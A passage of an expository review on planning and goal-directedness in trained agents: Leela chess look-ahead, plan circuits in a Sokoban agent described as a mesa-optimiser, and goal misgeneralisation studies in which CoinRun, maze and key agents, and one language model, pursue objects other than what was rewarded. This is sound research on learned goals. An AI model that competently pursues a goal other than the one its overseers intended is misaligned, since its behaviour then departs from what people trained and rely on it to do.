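In other puzzles, the top move at an intermediate layer was correct, but the final output was a different move. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these, which they call forgotten puzzles. In 87.3% the solution involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network played a quiet move instead. Some of the missed solutions were checkmates in two.

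The network still seemed to look ahead in these positions. The third move's destination square had an unusually strong influence, and probes could identify the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles the network solved. The researchers suspected that a learned preference for safe play was overriding the result. To test this, they adjusted the activations in one late layer so that the network put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats, and it then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

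This supports their explanation, but the adjustment did more than uncover answers the network had already found. On a general set of puzzles, the adjusted network also solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved before, and it failed 129 that the original network had solved. Puzzles often reward aggressive moves, so making the network more aggressive would help even where it had not calculated the solution.

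The mistakes don't seem to come from what the network was trained to imitate. When the researchers ran the training search on the forgotten puzzles, it put an average of 93.1% of its visits on the correct move. In a tree search, the engine visits a line more often if it turns out well, and this changes the engine's choice. In Leela's forward pass, a general preference can outweigh the result of looking ahead. The people who stopped considering a route once it reached a large loss also missed good outcomes because of a general aversion. But they stopped looking ahead, whereas Leela looks ahead and then plays a different move.

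### What newer work found

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, studied BT4, a newer and stronger Leela network. They broke its internal activity into thousands of features, many of which correspond to something a chess player would recognise, such as the squares an opposing rook defends.

In one position, White could give checkmate by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen. The network BT4 gave this move a probability of 28.8% and gave a higher probability, 35.8%, to a different capture. When the researchers altered a feature so that the black rook appeared to defend h7, the probability of the mating move fell to 9.3%, so the network was using the fact that the rook did not defend h7. But removing a white pawn on g2, which had no bearing on the checkmate, raised the probability to 91.7%. Any program that tried each legal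 move and checked for mate would have found the move with or without the pawn.

Lin and colleagues also compared the 100 most influential features for each of the network's two preferred moves. On average, the two sets shared only 7% of their combined features. BT4 therefore seems to process candidate moves largely in parallel and to bring the results together when it computes their probabilities. This fits the explanation of Cruz's result in which the alternatives compete only at the output.

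BT4 solved 99.6% of puzzles with a mate in one, 89.0% with a mate in three and 70.7% with a mate in five, where the mate lengths count only the winner's moves. A complete search to five moves would solve them all. The decline could mean that BT4 calculates less reliably at greater depth, but longer combinations may also be harder to recognise.

Miłosz and colleagues trained BT4 for about two thousand more steps, rewarding it for the results of games it played against itself without search. In their main results, puzzle accuracy rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, and accuracy on mates in four rose from 77% to 81%. The best version gained about 17 rating points, with a margin of error of 8, but the researchers caution that picking the best of many versions exaggerates the gain. The added training therefore improved the network only a little beyond what it had learned by imitating search.

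A version trained on puzzles alone solved 96.8% of the puzzles but lost about 258 rating points. This suggests that puzzle-solving is a poor measure of how well a network plays whole games, and most evidence of look-ahead in Leela comes from puzzles.

### Recognition or calculation

A network could play well in many positions by recognition, much as strong human players do. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero team, 2024) gives the example of a fortress, a defensive set-up that the stronger side can't break through. The paper's network found the only move that saved the game and correctly judged the position to be a draw. It is more plausible that the network recognised the set-up than that it followed every line to check that none of them wins.

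Jenner and colleagues found that, in the Leela network, information about a later move's square influences the first move. This information passes through an identifiable link and depends on components that track how pieces move from any square. The network appears to combine these relations in positions it hasn't memorised. This is a short calculation, even though training shaped every step. Recognising the current position isn't enough to explain these results, because a stored association could link an arrangement of pieces to a knight sacrifice without representing the later rook move.

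The look-ahead in Leela's policy network is much more limited than AlphaZero's search. AlphaZero can run more simulations on a difficult position, return to a move it has barely explored, and follow a line for as long as time allows. Leela's policy network uses the same fifteen layers for every position, and researchers have not found a process in it that repeatedly generates new lines and revises the choice of move according to where they lead. Most likely, learned recognition supplies most of the network's move preferences, and short look-ahead changes some of them in tactical positions.

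Even this look-ahead serves a fixed goal. Suppose the rules changed so that the player who gets checkmated wins. The search program could reverse the scores it gives to finished games and start choosing moves that get its own king checkmated, although its learned policy and values would guide it poorly at first. Leela's policy has no input for the new goal, so, like the frozen policy at the lever, it would carry on as before, looking ahead to the same checkmates and playing the same moves, which would now lose the game.

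## A puzzle-solving network that learned to plan

Leela's policy network has no memory between moves, but a network with memory can keep working on a plan while it acts. The best-understood example of such a network plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares called targets.

The training levels have a playable area of 8 by 8 squares, with walls, four boxes and four targets. The player moves up, down, left or right. Moving into a box pushes it one square if the next square is free. The player can't pull a box or push two at once.

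This makes some pushes impossible to undo. A box in a corner stays there for good, because the player would have to stand inside a wall to push it out. Other fatal pushes are harder to spot. Suppose a corridor has a target at its mouth with a box beside it, and another box and target at its far end. Pushing the near box onto its target blocks the corridor and makes the level unsolvable, even though it looks like progress. The player has to move the near box aside and come back to it later.

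### The network and its results

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a three-layer recurrent network to play Sokoban. Each layer has 32 channels, each holding one number for every square of the board. A layer updates a square's numbers using the numbers for that square and its immediate neighbours, the current board, and a summary of the layer's activity across the whole board. The network runs all three layers three times before each move, for a total of nine layers of computation, and keeps its numbers for the next move.

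The researchers trained the network with a model-free relative of REINFORCE that uses the network's own estimate of future reward as the baseline. They gave it no world model or search program. The agent gained 1 for each box it put on a target and 10 for finishing the level, and lost 1 for each box it took off a target and a small amount for each move.

They compared it with several other designs on levels that none of them had seen in training:

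| Agent | Solved after 20 million training steps | Solved after 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, three layers run three times | 80% | 99% |
| Large ResNet (a deep feedforward network) | 14% | 96% |
| Simpler feedforward network | 25% | 92% |
| I2A, which simulates futures with an explicit world model | 21% | 84% |
| Recurrent network without the grid layout | 5% | 74% |

The I2A score comes from a rerun by Guez and colleagues. I2A's developers had reported 90% under somewhat different training conditions, which is still below the scores of both feedforward networks.

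Guez and colleagues chose to define planning by its effects on behaviour. They expected a planner to generalise to new situations, learn from limited data and do better with more time to think. Their network met all three expectations:

- **Generalisation:** Its success rate fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven boxes, although it had trained on four. A smaller version, with one layer run once per move, lost 18.5%.
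- **Limited data:** When they trained on just 10,000 levels, the gap between its results on training levels and on new ones was 6.5 percentage points, compared with 33.5 for the smaller version.
- **Thinking time:** They made the agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. It then solved about 5% more levels of medium difficulty. The recurrent network without the grid layout did not improve.

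The strongest hint of planning is that the agent benefits from thinking time, even though it learns nothing new about the board while it waits. But the extra steps might help only because the network's activity needs time to settle before its learned rules of thumb work well. Researchers had to examine the network's internal activity to tell which explanation was right.

### Reading a plan from the activations

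In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush and colleagues studied a network of the same design. They count an agent as planning if it meets three conditions:

1. It forms plans, which are sequences of possible future actions.
2. It evaluates those plans by predicting their consequences.
3. The plans influence what it does.

An agent can meet these conditions without an explicit world model, as long as it predicts consequences somehow.

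Like the researchers who studied Leela, they trained probes on the network's activations to look for plans. One probe predicts whether the agent will step onto a given square again and, if so, from which direction it will next arrive. Another predicts whether the agent will push a box off that square and, if so, in which direction it will push the next one. Both have five possible answers: up, down, left, right and never. They found the correct answers by letting the agent finish each level and recording what it did.

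For each answer $k$, the probe computes a score from the 32 activations $g$ that one layer holds for the square:

$$l_k = w_k \cdot g$$

Training sets the weights $w_k$, and the probe picks the answer with the highest score.

The probes probably did not compute the predictions themselves, since they have only 160 parameters and the same kind of probe did far worse when it read the board directly. Probes that also read the neighbouring squares did only slightly better, so the network seems to store its predictions about each square at that square.

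The researchers also tested whether the network stores its plan as a sequence of actions, one for each future step. Probes for the next ten actions did only slightly better than the baseline. The plan is more like a map covered in arrows, where each arrow shows which way the agent or a box will next move off or onto a square.

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) used similar probes on hard levels, which a player can't solve just by taking the nearest reward. Its probe for boxes could predict over 90% of pushes 50 steps in advance.

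### Plans that change before the agent acts

Accurate predictions don't show that the network evaluates anything, so Bush and colleagues followed the arrows as they developed over the first few moves. In one level, the arrows first led a box down a short corridor. The box would have blocked the agent's way to another box, and within a few rounds of computation the arrows switched to a longer route. In another level, the arrows first led two boxes to the same target. One could reach only that target, and the network redirected the other.

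The network also adapted to changes it had not seen in training. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route, it found another route. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, it took the shortcut in some levels but not in others. It even formed routes between boxes and targets on boards with no agent, though some of these routes later disappeared.

The researchers chose these levels to make plans easy to see, and interpreting the pictures takes some judgement. They also used the sealed-corridor trap to test a clearer prediction. If the network works backwards from the far end of the corridor, a longer corridor should require more thinking time. With corridors of 2, 6, 10 and 14 squares, the agent needed 0, 1, 2 and 3 extra thinking steps to solve at least half of the levels. In the longest corridors, the probes detected a path growing from the far box towards the entrance.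 Once the path reached the entrance, the network dropped its plan to push the near box onto the target there.

### Changing the plan to change the behaviour

To find out whether the agent depends on its plans, Bush and colleagues changed the activations and observed what the agent did. They added a probe's weights for the answer they wanted to the activations for a square:

$$g' = g + w_k$$

This raises the score for answer $k$ by $w_k \cdot w_k$, which is always positive.

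The researchers built 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. The agent normally took the short one. They then changed the network's activations to mark the squares of the short route as "never" and the start of the long route with the direction needed to follow it. When they did this in the last layer, the agent took the long route in 98.8% of the walking levels and 80.6% of the pushing levels. Random changes of similar size had the same effect in 27.8% and 4.1% of the levels, respectively.

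The researchers could also improve the agent's play. Without time to think, the agent solved none of 200 levels with a corridor trap. When they wrote in a small part of the correct plan, such as stepping into the corridor, it could solve levels it otherwise failed. This change had the same effect as extra thinking, which is good evidence that the thinking helps by completing the plan.

These were simple, handmade levels. On the hard levels, Taufeeque and colleagues used a more precise method, which made the smallest change that raised an answer's score to a chosen level. It redirected a box as intended in 49.3% of cases. The rate was 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted any success that didn't lead to an obvious trap. In many of the failures, the intended push would have trapped a box.

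The network's own evaluation may have overridden the change. The researchers suggest another possible cause. They altered only the box's current square, so the plan for the surrounding squares still contradicted the change. When they stopped interfering, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it.

### Walking in circles to gain time

The 2024 study also explains why waiting helps. The agent solved some levels only when it had extra time. Without that time, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early. During the extra steps, the plan the probes could read became longer and more accurate.

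The agent sometimes gains this time by itself. It walks in a circle without touching a box and returns to where it started, even though every step costs reward. Taufeeque and colleagues found several signs that these circles give the network time to plan:

- Most circles began in the first five steps of a level, when the plan was least complete.
- The plan's accuracy improved about 60% faster per step during circles than at comparable times outside them.
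- Six forced waiting steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles.
- When the researchers replaced a circle with the same number of waiting steps, the agent then followed the same route for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels.

They also trained a version that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving, and it replaced many of its circling steps with waiting. The planning network of Jensen and colleagues also learned when to spend time thinking, but its designers had given it a separate action for imagining a path. The original Sokoban agent had only ordinary moves, and training led it to use some of them as pauses.

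### How the network builds a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how the network's weights construct a plan. They could read the plan directly from individual channels, without a probe. A high value at a square in a "push right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. Of the network's 96 channels, 59 hold parts of a path for a box, the agent or both, and the researchers call these path channels.

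The network builds a route in these steps:

1. **It starts paths at both ends.** The weights that process the board activate path channels around the boxes and next to the targets.
2. **It extends them.** Other weights copy activity from each square to the next, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The weights for going straight are stronger than those for turning.
3. **It stops at obstacles and targets.** Walls and targets add negative values, which prevent a path from running through them.
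4. **It removes dead ends.** The weights that extend a path also carry negative values back along it. The path weakens, and another can take its place.
5. **It settles on one direction.** Where two paths leave the same square in different directions, each suppresses the other, and the stronger one wins.
6. **It turns the route into a move.** The agent's channels copy the box's route, shifted by one square because the agent has to stand behind the box. Further channels pick out the move for the agent's current square and pass it to the output.

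A small grid shows how these steps fit together. Label the columns A to E from the left and the rows 1 to 5 from the top. There is a box at B2 and a target at D4, and all the other squares are free. In simplified form, the channels fill up like this:

| Stage | "Push right" is active at | "Push down" is active at |
|---|---|---|
| Start | B2, C4 | B2, D3 |
| After one extension | B2, C2, B4, C4 | B2, B3, D2, D3 |

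C4 and D3 are active at the start because pushing a box right from C4 or down from D3 would put it on the target. After one extension, the paths from the two ends meet and form two complete routes, one going right twice and then down twice, the other going down twice and then right twice. Both routes start at B2, so "right" and "down" compete there until one suppresses the other. If "down" wins, the agent's channels place a move down at B1, the square behind the box.

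If there is a wall at D3, the route that starts by going right turns down at D2 and runs into it. The wall produces a negative value, which spreads back through D2 and C2 to the box at B2. This weakens "right" at B2, so the network chooses "down" instead.

The network can also plan two different pushes from the same square. It stores the later one in a long-term channel and moves it to a short-term channel once the first push is over.

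### Evidence for this account

To test whether the network relies on the path channels, the 2025 study erased the values they had stored from the previous move and let the network recompute those values from the current board. The share of medium-difficulty levels the network solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. The number of channels explains only part of the difference, because erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still reduced the share by 41.3%.

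Taufeeque and colleagues also edited the channels to make the agent take a different action, and measured how often this worked:

| What they edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Channels that pass the next move to the output | 99.7% |
| Channels that pick out the move at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box and agent paths together | 88.1% |
| Box paths | 86.3% |
| Agent paths | 53.2% |
| Box plan, using the 2024 probe | 82.5% |
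| Agent plan, using the 2024 probe | 20.7% |

The two highest scores are weak evidence about planning, since those channels come just before the action and any network needs something like them. The score for box paths is better evidence. The score for agent paths is lower partly because those paths matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, but the test also included moves when it was.

The best evidence that the network removes dead ends comes from a large level in which a path ran into a wall. When the researchers made the negative values at the wall positive, the network planned a route straight through it. They repeated this on cases from 512 levels where a path had suddenly weakened next to a negative value. The change prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term ones. Negative values in the short-term channels also serve other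 purposes, such as competition between directions, which may explain the lower figure.

Their account also helped them fix a failure. On boards much larger than those in training, the values faded before a path was complete. In a zigzag level, for example, the network failed once the board was larger than 15 by 15. They multiplied the weights that maintain and extend paths by 1.2, and the network could then solve zigzags up to 25 by 25. Four other networks, trained from different random starting points, developed similar channels and weights.

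### Whether the network searches

Bush and colleagues compare the network's method to bidirectional search, in which a program searches forwards from the start and backwards from the goal until the two searches meet. The backward search resembles the reasoning of Aristotle's doctor.

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues doubted that the network searches in the strict sense of generating several plans, estimating the value of each and choosing the best. They could not find a stored value for each plan, and the thinking time a level required did not correlate with the number of positions a standard search program would examine. They had low confidence in this conclusion because the network might search in a way their tests missed.

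The 2025 results suggest how both descriptions can be partly right. Two routes can exist in the network at once and compete square by square, without the network comparing their total lengths. The researchers demonstrated this by writing two unfinished routes into the network's memory, one of 13 squares and one of 7. The network took the longer route when both were two squares short of the target, but took the shorter one when the longer route was three squares short and the shorter still two.

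The network therefore tends to choose whichever route connects first. Short routes normally connect sooner, so this gives good results without recording their length. This form of evaluation is crude, but it depends on predicted consequences, because a route that would run into a wall loses strength before the agent takes a step. This satisfies the three conditions, even if the network never compares complete plans.

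Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call the network a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that itself pursues a goal through internal reasoning. The network works out which pushes would bring boxes to targets, so it uses means-end reasoning in this limited domain. But training fixed its end, as it did for Leela, so the network would keep planning routes to the targets even if moving boxes there became worthless.

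The account is incomplete. The agent sometimes pushes one box partway, moves another and then returns to the first, and the researchers can't explain when it switches. A slight change to an obstacle's shape can also change the chosen plan for no apparent reason. The researchers also could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels.

In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) partially checked the earlier findings. They gave groups of AI agents a trained Sokoban network and asked whether it plans, without giving them web access or the 2025 paper by Bush and colleagues. On average, the agents recovered 75.8% of the paper's 11 main findings. They did better with probes than with interventions and did not discover that the network plans from both ends. The paper may have been in the training data of the agents' language models, so this is weaker evidence than an independent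 replication.

### Agents without memory, and other games

The Sokoban network runs its layers three times per move and keeps the result for the next move, so it does not choose its moves in a strictly single pass. By its tenth move, a plan can have gone through 90 layers of computation. Bush and colleagues also examined a version with nine layers that run only once per move. It had similar plans and benefited from thinking time, but it still carried its memory from move to move.

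A ResNet provides a stricter test because it has no memory and must form any plan anew at each move. Bush and colleagues trained one with 24 blocks of layers. Probes for box movements became more accurate up to about the tenth block, and probes for the agent's movements up to about the sixteenth. This suggests that the network first plans where the boxes should go and then how the agent should move them. In one level, the plan decoded from early layers had two boxes going to the same target, and the plan decoded from later layers had one going to a different target.

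Changing the plan also changed the ResNet's behaviour, most reliably when the change was made in the first block. A change there can affect every later block, so this doesn't mean that the first block completes the plan. In two of the four levels illustrated, the ResNet had no successful plan by the tenth block. The researchers regard these results as preliminary, but Taufeeque and colleagues also report a plan in a ResNet that influences its actions. A single pass therefore seems to be enough for some planning in Sokoban.

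Sokoban suits this kind of network unusually well. Its rules are local, the network's channels have the same layout as the board, and boxes and targets are obvious places to start a path. Bush and colleagues also tried the design on Mini PacMan, a maze game in which the player eats food and avoids ghosts. Their original probe for the agent's movements found little, but one limited to the next 16 steps did better. The paths it found often led to a power pill or a ghost that the agent could eat, and they changed more than the plans in Sokoban did. The probes were not very accurate, and the researchers describe the results as very preliminary.

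*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) studies a more open-ended setting, where an agent sees only part of its surroundings and has to avoid predators and find food from sources that run out. Recurrent agents trained model-free behaved in structured ways that looked like planning. The study analysed their paths and choices and decoded information from their memory. These methods give weaker evidence of planning than an intervention would.

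The benefit of repeated computation extends beyond Sokoban. Ghugare, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that earlier designs of this kind needed a complete view of the board from above. They built a simpler recurrent policy that doesn't need one and tested it on 31 tasks, including light-switch puzzles and the control of simulated robots. Running the same layer more times generally improved results without adding parameters, though it helped only slightly in some navigation tasks.

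Their policies also did better than feedforward networks with up to five times as many parameters when the goals were further away than any in training. These results are behavioural, like those of Guez and colleagues, so they don't show whether the policies form plans or just apply better rules of thumb.

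## Game agents that pursue the wrong object

The Sokoban network works out routes for its boxes before it moves them. Other trained agents head for an object just as skilfully, although nobody has shown that they look ahead. If someone moves the object, these agents sometimes keep heading for where it used to be.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed that agents in simple video games can pursue the wrong object. They trained feedforward networks, which choose each action in a single pass, for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels.

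In the game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the dangers but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

Three more experiments had a similar design:

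| What earned reward | Training levels | Test levels | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching cheese in a maze | Cheese in the top-right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the top-right corner |
| Reaching a yellow line in a maze | A yellow line | A red line and a yellow gem | Chose the gem 89% of the time |
| Opening chests, each of which uses up a key | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

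Collecting every key makes sense when keys are scarce, but half the keys on the test levels were useless. In Haas's coffee example, collecting these spare keys would be like grinding more beans when there are already enough for the pot. The detours also delayed the reward from the last chest. Training discounted rewards by 0.1% for each step of delay, so a 50-step detour for a spare key would reduce that chest's value by about 5%. The agent occasionally headed for the pictures in the corner of the screen that show the keys it already held, and spent the rest of the episode trying to collect them.

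It is hard to say whether the coin agent was heading for the wall at the end or simply moving right. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent went through it all 114 times it got there. But the network's estimate of future reward, which guided its training, peaked just before the wall and was about the same whether or not a coin was visible. The policy and this estimate had therefore come to favour different things. The coin still influenced the policy somewhat, since the agent collected it more often than an agent that couldn't see it would have.

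### Telling a wrong goal from a lack of skill

An agent that can't cope with a new situation gets stuck or moves at random. Langosco and colleagues distinguish this from goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities but uses them to pursue something other than what earned reward in training. To make the distinction precise, they compare two explanations of a route $\tau$:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R) \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

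The test compares two probabilities for the route a policy takes. The first is the average probability of the route for agents that each pursue some goal $R$, weighted by how plausible each goal was beforehand. The second is the same average for "devices", simple rules $d$ that respond to whatever is directly ahead. A policy has misgeneralised if it earns little reward but its routes are more probable for the goal-pursuing agents than for the devices.

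The researchers tried this on a 20-by-20 grid, using routes they had constructed themselves. One route went straight to the goal's old position after the goal had moved, and the calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent with a goal had produced it. The probability was 0.07 for another route, which moved at random from an unfamiliar starting point unless it met a memorised path. The calculation is impractical for complex games, where researchers have to judge by watching the agent. It also doesn't show how an agent produces its routes, because a goal can predict a route well even if nothing inside the agent represents that goal.

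The coin agent looks habitual by the psychologists' test, because it goes to the end of the level even when nothing there is worth having. But it had never reached an end without a coin, so it could not have learned that such an end is worthless. Heyes and Dickinson's thirsty rats were in a similar position, because they had never tasted the sugar solution while thirsty.

### How much variety corrects the goal

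The coin agent misgeneralised far less when 2% of its training levels had the coin in a random place. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of each training level, which was enough for the agent to collect coins anywhere.

Other games need more varied training levels. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, rebuilt the cheese and key games. Ordinary training kept producing the wrong goal until about 10% of levels rewarded it differently from the intended one. In a third game, where the cheese usually sat on a dish, 1% was enough. Such levels have little influence when they are rare, because a policy that always goes to the corner can still collect about 99% of the available reward if only 1% of levels put the cheese elsewhere.

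The researchers then tried training methods that favour levels with high regret, the gap between the reward the agent gets and the most it could have got. A corner-seeking policy has high regret on levels where the cheese is elsewhere, so those levels appear more often in training. In the corner-cheese game, this corrected the agent's goal when only 1% of levels were informative. The strongest version worked well in all three games with as few as one informative level in 100,000, but it relied on an exact calculation of the best possible reward. When it estimated that reward from experience instead, it did worse than ordinary training in the key game.

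Useless keys can also distract a language model. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B navigate small mazes written as text. It succeeded every time it needed a key to open a door. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. They argue that behaviour alone can't establish what an agent is pursuing, and that researchers also need to examine its internal representations.

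### Inside a maze-solving policy

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) had already examined one of Langosco's maze agents in this way. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5-by-5 area at the top right of the maze. When the cheese could be anywhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes went towards the top-right corner. In some mazes it reached neither.

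The researchers analysed about 5,000 mazes with a decision square, where the route to the cheese and the route to the corner separate. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Three distances predicted whether it would do so with 82.4% accuracy:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

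The agent was more likely to go to the cheese when these distances were shorter. The first mattered most, and prediction accuracy fell to 75.9% without it. The effect of the third, the straight-line distance, is surprising because an agent looking for the shortest path would respond to the number of steps, even if the cheese was just on the other side of a wall. But the evidence that straight-line distance has its own effect is modest, because leaving it out only lowered accuracy to 81.7% and it is closely correlated with the number of steps.

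About halfway through the network, 128 channels each hold a 16-by-16 grid of activations that corresponds to the maze. By moving the cheese and inspecting these grids, the researchers found 11 channels that tracked its position. They replaced the activations in those channels with activations from another maze. The agent's most likely move at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly through the cheese's location, but they seem to carry some other information too.

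The researchers could also redirect the agent by editing these channels. They set one of the layer's 32,768 activations, in channel 55, to a high value. The agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This worked better for places near the path to the top-right corner.

To measure the effect, the researchers removed the cheese and calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities of each step on the direct route to a chosen square. In 13-by-13 mazes, this was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. With a probability of 0.65 at every step, an agent would complete a ten-step route without a wrong move only about 1% of the time. Putting real cheese on the square was more effective than either edit, which suggests that the network also tracks cheese in ways the researchers hadn't found.

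A different edit made the agent less likely to go to the cheese. The researchers recorded how the layer's activations differed with and without cheese, and subtracted this difference as the agent moved through the maze. They made a similar "corner" edit by comparing activations in a maze and in a version of it that extended further into the top right. Adding that difference made the agent more likely to head for the corner, and the two edits could work together. But adding the cheese difference did not make the agent seek cheese more, and subtracting the corner difference did not make it avoid the corner.

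### One goal or several attractions

On one reading, the agent represents a goal internally. Mini and colleagues call the 11 channels part of a goal representation, and the redirection experiments support this. In many different mazes, the rest of the network uses the location these channels mark. When the researchers change the mark, the agent can often find its way to the new place, which it couldn't do if it had only memorised a set of turns.

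However, the channels might only record where the cheese is. Subtracting the cheese difference often had the same effect as removing the cheese from the maze. In Heyes and Dickinson's terms, this edit changes something like a belief about the cheese's location, not a desire for it. The corner edit is closer to changing a desire, but it worked in only one direction.

On the other reading, the agent has several tendencies, and the situation determines which one it follows. It tends to move towards the top right and towards nearby cheese. Together, these would have worked well in training, because the first would bring the agent near the cheese and the second would take it the rest of the way. This reading explains why the distances predict its choices and why the researchers could alter the two tendencies separately. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues multiple, context-dependent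 goals.

An agent whose choices depend on context can still have stable preferences, though. Someone might prefer one café but go to another when it is much closer. An agent that valued both the cheese and the corner, and weighed the length of each route, would also switch between them. An effect of straight-line distance would be harder to explain this way, but the evidence for such an effect is modest.

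Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested more directly whether maze agents have consistent preferences. They trained 108 agents to reach objects with particular colours and shapes, either one object or two in succession. They then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects and fitted a score to every object, so that a larger difference in scores meant a more reliable choice. In 89.73% of pairs left out of the fitting, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often, although training had not required the agents to rank objects consistently.

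Separate attractions can produce a consistent ranking, even without a single goal. Suppose an agent's attraction to crosses is worth 2 points and its attraction to red is worth 1. A red cross then scores 3, a black cross 2 and a red ring 1, so the agent always ranks them in that order. Brown and Young's own model of how preferences develop in training adds up attractions in this way, and it fits the agents' choices well.

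They also found that agents trained on a second object still preferred features of the first, which suggests that agents add new preferences to old ones instead of replacing them. Shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues found with the gem. It is therefore risky to generalise from one pair of objects about which features attract an agent.

### A hand on the right wall

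A much simpler agent could reach the cheese more reliably than the trained network by following the wall on its right. It turns right wherever it can, otherwise goes straight, otherwise turns left, and turns back at dead ends. In a simply connected maze (one with no loops or free-standing walls), this takes it through every corridor.

The mazes that Mini and colleagues used have no loops. An agent that follows the wall on one side therefore crosses each link between neighbouring squares at most twice. A maze with 97 open squares has 96 such links, so the agent finds the cheese within 192 steps, without a map or any information about the cheese's location. But if a maze has a free-standing wall, the agent can circle it forever.

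This rule seemed somewhat goal-directed to one participant in the discussion of *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?*. Another replied that it depended on where the rule came from, since a hard-coded rule clearly needs no model, but an agent that learned the rule would presumably have inferred it from a learned model of mazes. But learning the rule doesn't require such a model, because reward can strengthen a tendency to turn right at openings without the agent representing a maze, just as REINFORCE strengthens turns in the rat's maze.

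The first participant, who saw goal-directedness as a spectrum, had meant the hard-coded version and stood by the description. They considered an agent less goal-directed if it has a model but fails to update it when the environment changes. They acknowledged that others see something closer to a threshold, often because those people think intelligence and generalisation require a process like search.

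The wall-following agent takes the same route until it reaches the cheese, wherever the cheese is. The trained network can turn a different way at the decision square when the cheese moves or when someone edits a single activation. The network reaches the cheese less often than the wall-follower, but its route depends on where its target is, which is a good reason to place it further along the spectrum.

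If goal-directedness requires planning towards an internally represented goal, it is still unclear whether the network is goal-directed. Mini and colleagues found where the network represents the cheese's position, but not how it uses that representation to choose its next move. In a maze full of dead ends, heading straight for that position would often fail, so the network must also use information about the walls. It might look ahead along possible routes, or use some simpler method that works in mazes without loops.

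## Language models that answer without written reasoning

The maze and Sokoban agents have to move at every step, even if they haven't finished working out a route. But a language model runs one forward pass for each token it writes, and it can write other tokens before its answer. If someone asks for 17 × 24, the model can first write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68. The pass that begins the answer then only has to add two numbers that are already in the text.

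A model can also use written steps to name an option, predict where it would lead, reject it and try another. Choosing this way is means-end reasoning in the ordinary sense, spread over hundreds or thousands of passes. It is less clear how much a model can work out when it must answer immediately.

### Why reward can favour thinking

In 2025, Guo and colleagues used model-free reinforcement learning to train a language model on mathematics problems, and the model began to write out what looked like deliberation. This kind of training may seem an unlikely way to teach a model to reason, because it only strengthens whatever tends to come before reward, and writing down a step earns no reward by itself and changes nothing outside the model.

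Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, explain how this can happen. Their agent has a thought state, $\tau$, and its environment has a state, $s$. At each step, the agent either acts on the environment or takes a thought action, which changes only $\tau$. Thinking delays every later reward, and each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by a discount factor $\gamma$. Training therefore favours a thought action only if

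$$\gamma\, v(s,\tau') > r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[v(s',\tau)] \quad \text{for every action } a$$

The left side is the discounted value of staying in the same place with a new thought state, $\tau'$. The right side is the reward for acting now plus the discounted value of wherever the action leads.

The example is a corridor of ten squares with a reward at the right-hand end and a discount factor of 0.9. The untrained agent always walks left in one thought state and always walks right in the other. Suppose the reward is 1 and the agent is three steps away in the walk-left state. The walk-right state is worth 0.9² = 0.81 there, so switching to it is worth 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.73. Stepping right without switching is worth nothing, because the agent would then walk left again. The agent therefore learns to switch thought states before it walks.

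This advantage is temporary. On the square next to the reward, walking right earns 1, while thinking first is worth 0.9. Once the agent has learned to walk straight to the reward from there, it can learn to do so from the square before, and so on back along the corridor. After ten rounds of improvement, it no longer thinks. Hanna and Corrado prove that the best policy in their model never thinks, because thinking would only delay its actions.

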